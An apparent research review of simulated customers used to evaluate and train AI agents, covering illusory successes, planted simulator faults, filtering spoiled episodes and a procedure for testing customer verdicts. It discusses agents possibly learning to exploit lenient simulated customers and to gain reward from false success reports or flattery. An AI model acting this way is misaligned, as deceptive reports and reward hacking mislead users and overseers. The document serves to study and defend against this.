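| Fault | Standard customer | Goal tracking | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint | 44.8% | 39.3% | 21.7% |
| Leaves part of the goal undone | 18.5% | 20.9% | 10.6% |
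| Invents facts | 16.1% | 25.2% | 11.5% |
| Ends too soon | 8.4% | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| Confirms something without grounds | 8.0% | 6.5% | 4.9% |

They also counted what they call illusory successes, in which the agent passed the task but the customer had broken at least one criterion:

illusory share = passed episodes with a faulty customer / all passed episodes

The figure was 33.6% for ARGUS and 48.1% to 60.6% for the five other designs. Many of these customers revealed information too early or gave in when the agent struggled.

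The task in an illusory success did pass its check, so it isn't a false accept. But the agent had an easier job than the brief was meant to set, and training reinforces whatever it did. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to exploit customers who make the job easier, as the Baidu agents may have done with predictable replies, but they didn't train an agent to test this. The measure is strict, because one minor breach makes a success illusory. The same Qwen model was both the agent and the judge.

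Better conduct by the simulated customer doesn't always raise the agent's success rate. With ARGUS, the conduct score rose for all six underlying models on both retail and airline tasks. The agent's success rate rose for all six on retail tasks but fell for four on airline tasks. A developer therefore can't choose a simulated customer by seeing which one lets the agent succeed most often.

### Ten planted faults

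The studies above rely on scores for the simulated user's conduct. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted faults to test whether such scores reflect serious ones. They started from records of real people working with agents on projects such as apps, games and designs. A language model wrote a profile of each person, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra used the profile to play that person with a new agent. Each session ran once normally and once with a planted fault, using the same opening request, files and agent both times.

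They then scored both versions with three existing evaluation suites: SimulatorArena, from Dou and colleagues, and the newer VISTA and SWE-Together. They counted a suite as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures was reliably lower for the faulty version, meaning that the 95% interval for the drop was entirely above zero.

| Planted fault | Change to the simulated user | Existing suites that caught it | Main measure that caught it in the new suite |
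|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors | None | Ranking of agents |
| Lasting grudge | Stays dissatisfied even with good work | All three | Ranking of agents |
| Approving broken work | Accepts errors and missing parts | SimulatorArena | Mix of user actions |
| Stopping early | Gets about half the real user's turns | SWE-Together | Requirements |
| Telling all at once | States every requirement in the first two messages | All three | Mix of user actions |
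| Changed goal | Pursues a different product | VISTA | Goal |
| Dropped requirements | Loses the fixed requirements in its profile | SWE-Together | Requirements |
| Changed manner | Writes in a contrasting style | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together | Persona |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening | SimulatorArena, VISTA | Persona |
| Debugging for the agent | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes | All three | Persona |

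SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten, and VISTA caught five. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues combined each suite's measures into one score, all three scores were usually higher for the users that approved broken work. The faulty version scored higher than the normal one in 66% of pairs for SimulatorArena, 63% for VISTA and 71% for SWE-Together, counting ties as half.

The measures help explain this. SWE-Together, for example, counts frustration and corrections as bad signs, and a simulated user that accepts everything rarely shows either. SimulatorArena detected the fault, but only through a score for the user's writing. A developer who chose simulated customers for training by their combined scores would tend to keep those that are easiest to satisfy.

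### How the new suite caught all ten

The new suite compares simulated and real users at three levels. At the first, it ranks the agents by the reactions they get:

satisfaction = (acceptances + normal endings − corrections − rejections) / number of reactions

It then compares the ranking with one based on real users' reactions, which allows it to detect favouritism. A simulated customer who is kind to one agent can seem reasonable in every conversation, so the bias shows up only when one compares how it treats different agents. The comparison narrowly detected this bias, as agreement between the two rankings fell by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. SimulatorArena's own ranking measure fell by 0.03 and just missed the threshold.

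The second level compares whole populations of users. One of its measures adds up the overlap between what simulated and real users do:

overlap = sum, over all kinds of action, of the smaller of the two shares

The actions include reporting a bug, refining the work and telling the agent to proceed. Simulated users who approve broken work take a different mix of actions from real users, and the overlap between the two mixes fell by 10.6 points out of 100. The third level compares the goal, requirements and persona in each simulated conversation with those in the real session.

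### The limits of planting one's own faults

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed the new suite after finding gaps in the old ones, and tested it on the same ten faults. Catching all ten is therefore weaker evidence that the suite would catch faults nobody planted. In a fair test, another group would choose new faults after the suite was finished.

The faults were also present in every conversation. When only half of the conversations in a population had a user that approved broken work, the action measure scored the mixed population higher than the normal one 83% of the time. The normal simulated users may have been more critical than real people, in which case adding some lenient users would have made the average more realistic. Similarly, the normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so making them stop early raised the population scores.

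Filtering out individual faulty conversations is harder still. To remove 95% of the conversations with a third-level fault, the best measure also had to discard 90% of the normal ones. People weren't much better at spotting faults. Given two conversations, they picked the faulty one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 66% of the time when the fault was approving broken work.

Faults can also occur without anyone planting them. In one normal session, the user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel, and the image tool failed for both agents that tried. One agent drew the images in code instead, while the other supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect", although it had access to evidence about the files in the workspace.

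The new suite's most important omission, for an agent trained on approval, is a user that judges sincerely but is deceived. The planted user approves broken work because its instructions tell it to. A simulated customer that believes a false report of a refund may keep to its goal, requirements and manner perfectly, and would then pass most of the suite's checks.

A simulator that scores well for conduct also won't necessarily train agents well. A simulator from Phan and colleagues came last of the six that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared, yet in Phan and colleagues' experiment their simulator produced better agents than GPT-5.5 did. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but nobody has shown that a higher score on this suite leads to a better-trained agent.

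### Leaving out episodes that the customer spoiled

*AutoForge* has a language model check whether the simulated customer gave false information, went beyond its instructions or failed to answer a question it could have answered. Cai and colleagues drop attempts with any of these errors from training before calculating the advantages.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the kettle and lamp task succeed, and three of the six failures happen only because the simulated customer gave the wrong order number. Standard GRPO gives all six failures an advantage of −0.58, including the three in which the agent did nothing wrong. Dropping those three changes the advantages to +1.22 for each success and −0.82 for each remaining failure.

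Cai and colleagues report that this made the reward steadier during training, and that without it the reward drifted down in the later stages. They don't compare the finished agents on a benchmark. The curve may also overstate the benefit, since leaving failed attempts out of the plotted average would raise it even if the agent learned nothing extra.

Using a stronger model as the customer had a clearer effect, though only in testing. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the same trained agent's success rate rose from 76.3% to 90.4% on telecom tasks, where the customer has to use tools, but only from 74.8% to 76.3% on retail tasks. A better prompt for GPT-4.1 made almost no difference.

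*AutoForge* gives detailed instructions for spotting the simulated customer's errors, but they don't cover giving in to the agent. This omission doesn't matter much there because the reward is based on the final database, but giving in is one of the most important faults to look for when the reward is based on the customer's verdict. Dropping episodes in which the customer makes an error can also protect a bad agent. If the agent's rambling question made the customer forget the lamp, the agent escapes the penalty for a failure it helped cause.

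### A test of the verdict itself

The studies above suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to reward the agent when the simulated customer judges that its goal was met, although nobody has carried out the procedure as a whole.

1. **Check the customer's conduct.** Compare its conversations with its brief, part by part. Where the customer has tools, a program should check its actions as well. In 54 of Jain and Sandhu's telecom episodes, the customer skipped a required action, and in 23 of those the language-model judge found no fault at all.

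2. **Feed it known false reports.** Stop a conversation just before the agent's last message, insert a prepared ending and ask for the verdict. The endings should include a real success, an admitted failure, a false report, a refund openly made as store credit, and a report that leaves out the lamp. Some versions of the false report should add flattery or a request to confirm.

3. **Measure false accepts for each kind of ending.** An average can hide one weakness that training will later find. The developer should also subtract the acceptance rate for admitted failures from the rate for false reports, because the difference is what the agent gains by lying. If the customer rejects 100 false reports out of 100, the true false-accept rate could still be as high as about 3%.

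4. **Repeat with fresh agents during training.** At regular intervals, collect new failures from the current agent, using a state check to identify them, and count how many the customer accepts. A second training run from the same starting model is useful too, because it may discover a different weakness.

5. **Recheck when the model, prompt or tasks change.** A newer or more expensive customer isn't necessarily more faithful. In Jain and Sandhu's test, GPT-4.1 mini satisfied every criterion in 75% of episodes and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 60%.

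If the simulated customer sees only messages, the second step just measures how readily it accepts the agent's claims, and a low false-accept rate would mean that it also rejects many real refunds. The test is more useful if the customer has independent evidence, such as the automatic confirmation email.

Researchers have tried some of these steps, but mostly on raters other than the simulated customer:

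| Step | What has been tried | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Check conduct | Several teams have compared customers with their briefs | That better conduct gives better verdicts |
| Feed false reports | Mohammadi planted errors for a separate judge | Using them on the customer's own verdict |
| Measure false accepts | Bodhwani and colleagues compared outside raters with a state check | Measuring the gain from lying for each kind of ending |
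| Repeat during training | Gašić and colleagues did this with human callers | Doing it with a simulated customer and fresh agents |
| Recheck after changes | Bodhwani and colleagues recommend it for evaluations | That it would catch a new weakness in time |

Bodhwani and colleagues come closest to the whole procedure. They deliberately weakened some agents to test whether the scores would fall as they should. The real success rate was 66% for the good agents and 5% for the weakened ones. The policy-aware judge's score fell from 0.54 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but satisfaction hardly changed. They recommend checking again whenever the set-up changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. They also tried to correct the scores using results from other agents and tasks, but the corrections didn't work for new ones, so they can't replace another check.

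A fixed set-up is enough for an evaluation, but in training the agent changes with every update, so the fourth step is the riskiest to skip. If false accepts start to rise, more training with the same customer will probably make them more common. The developer should go back to an earlier version of the agent and change the reward, or give the customer better evidence, before continuing.
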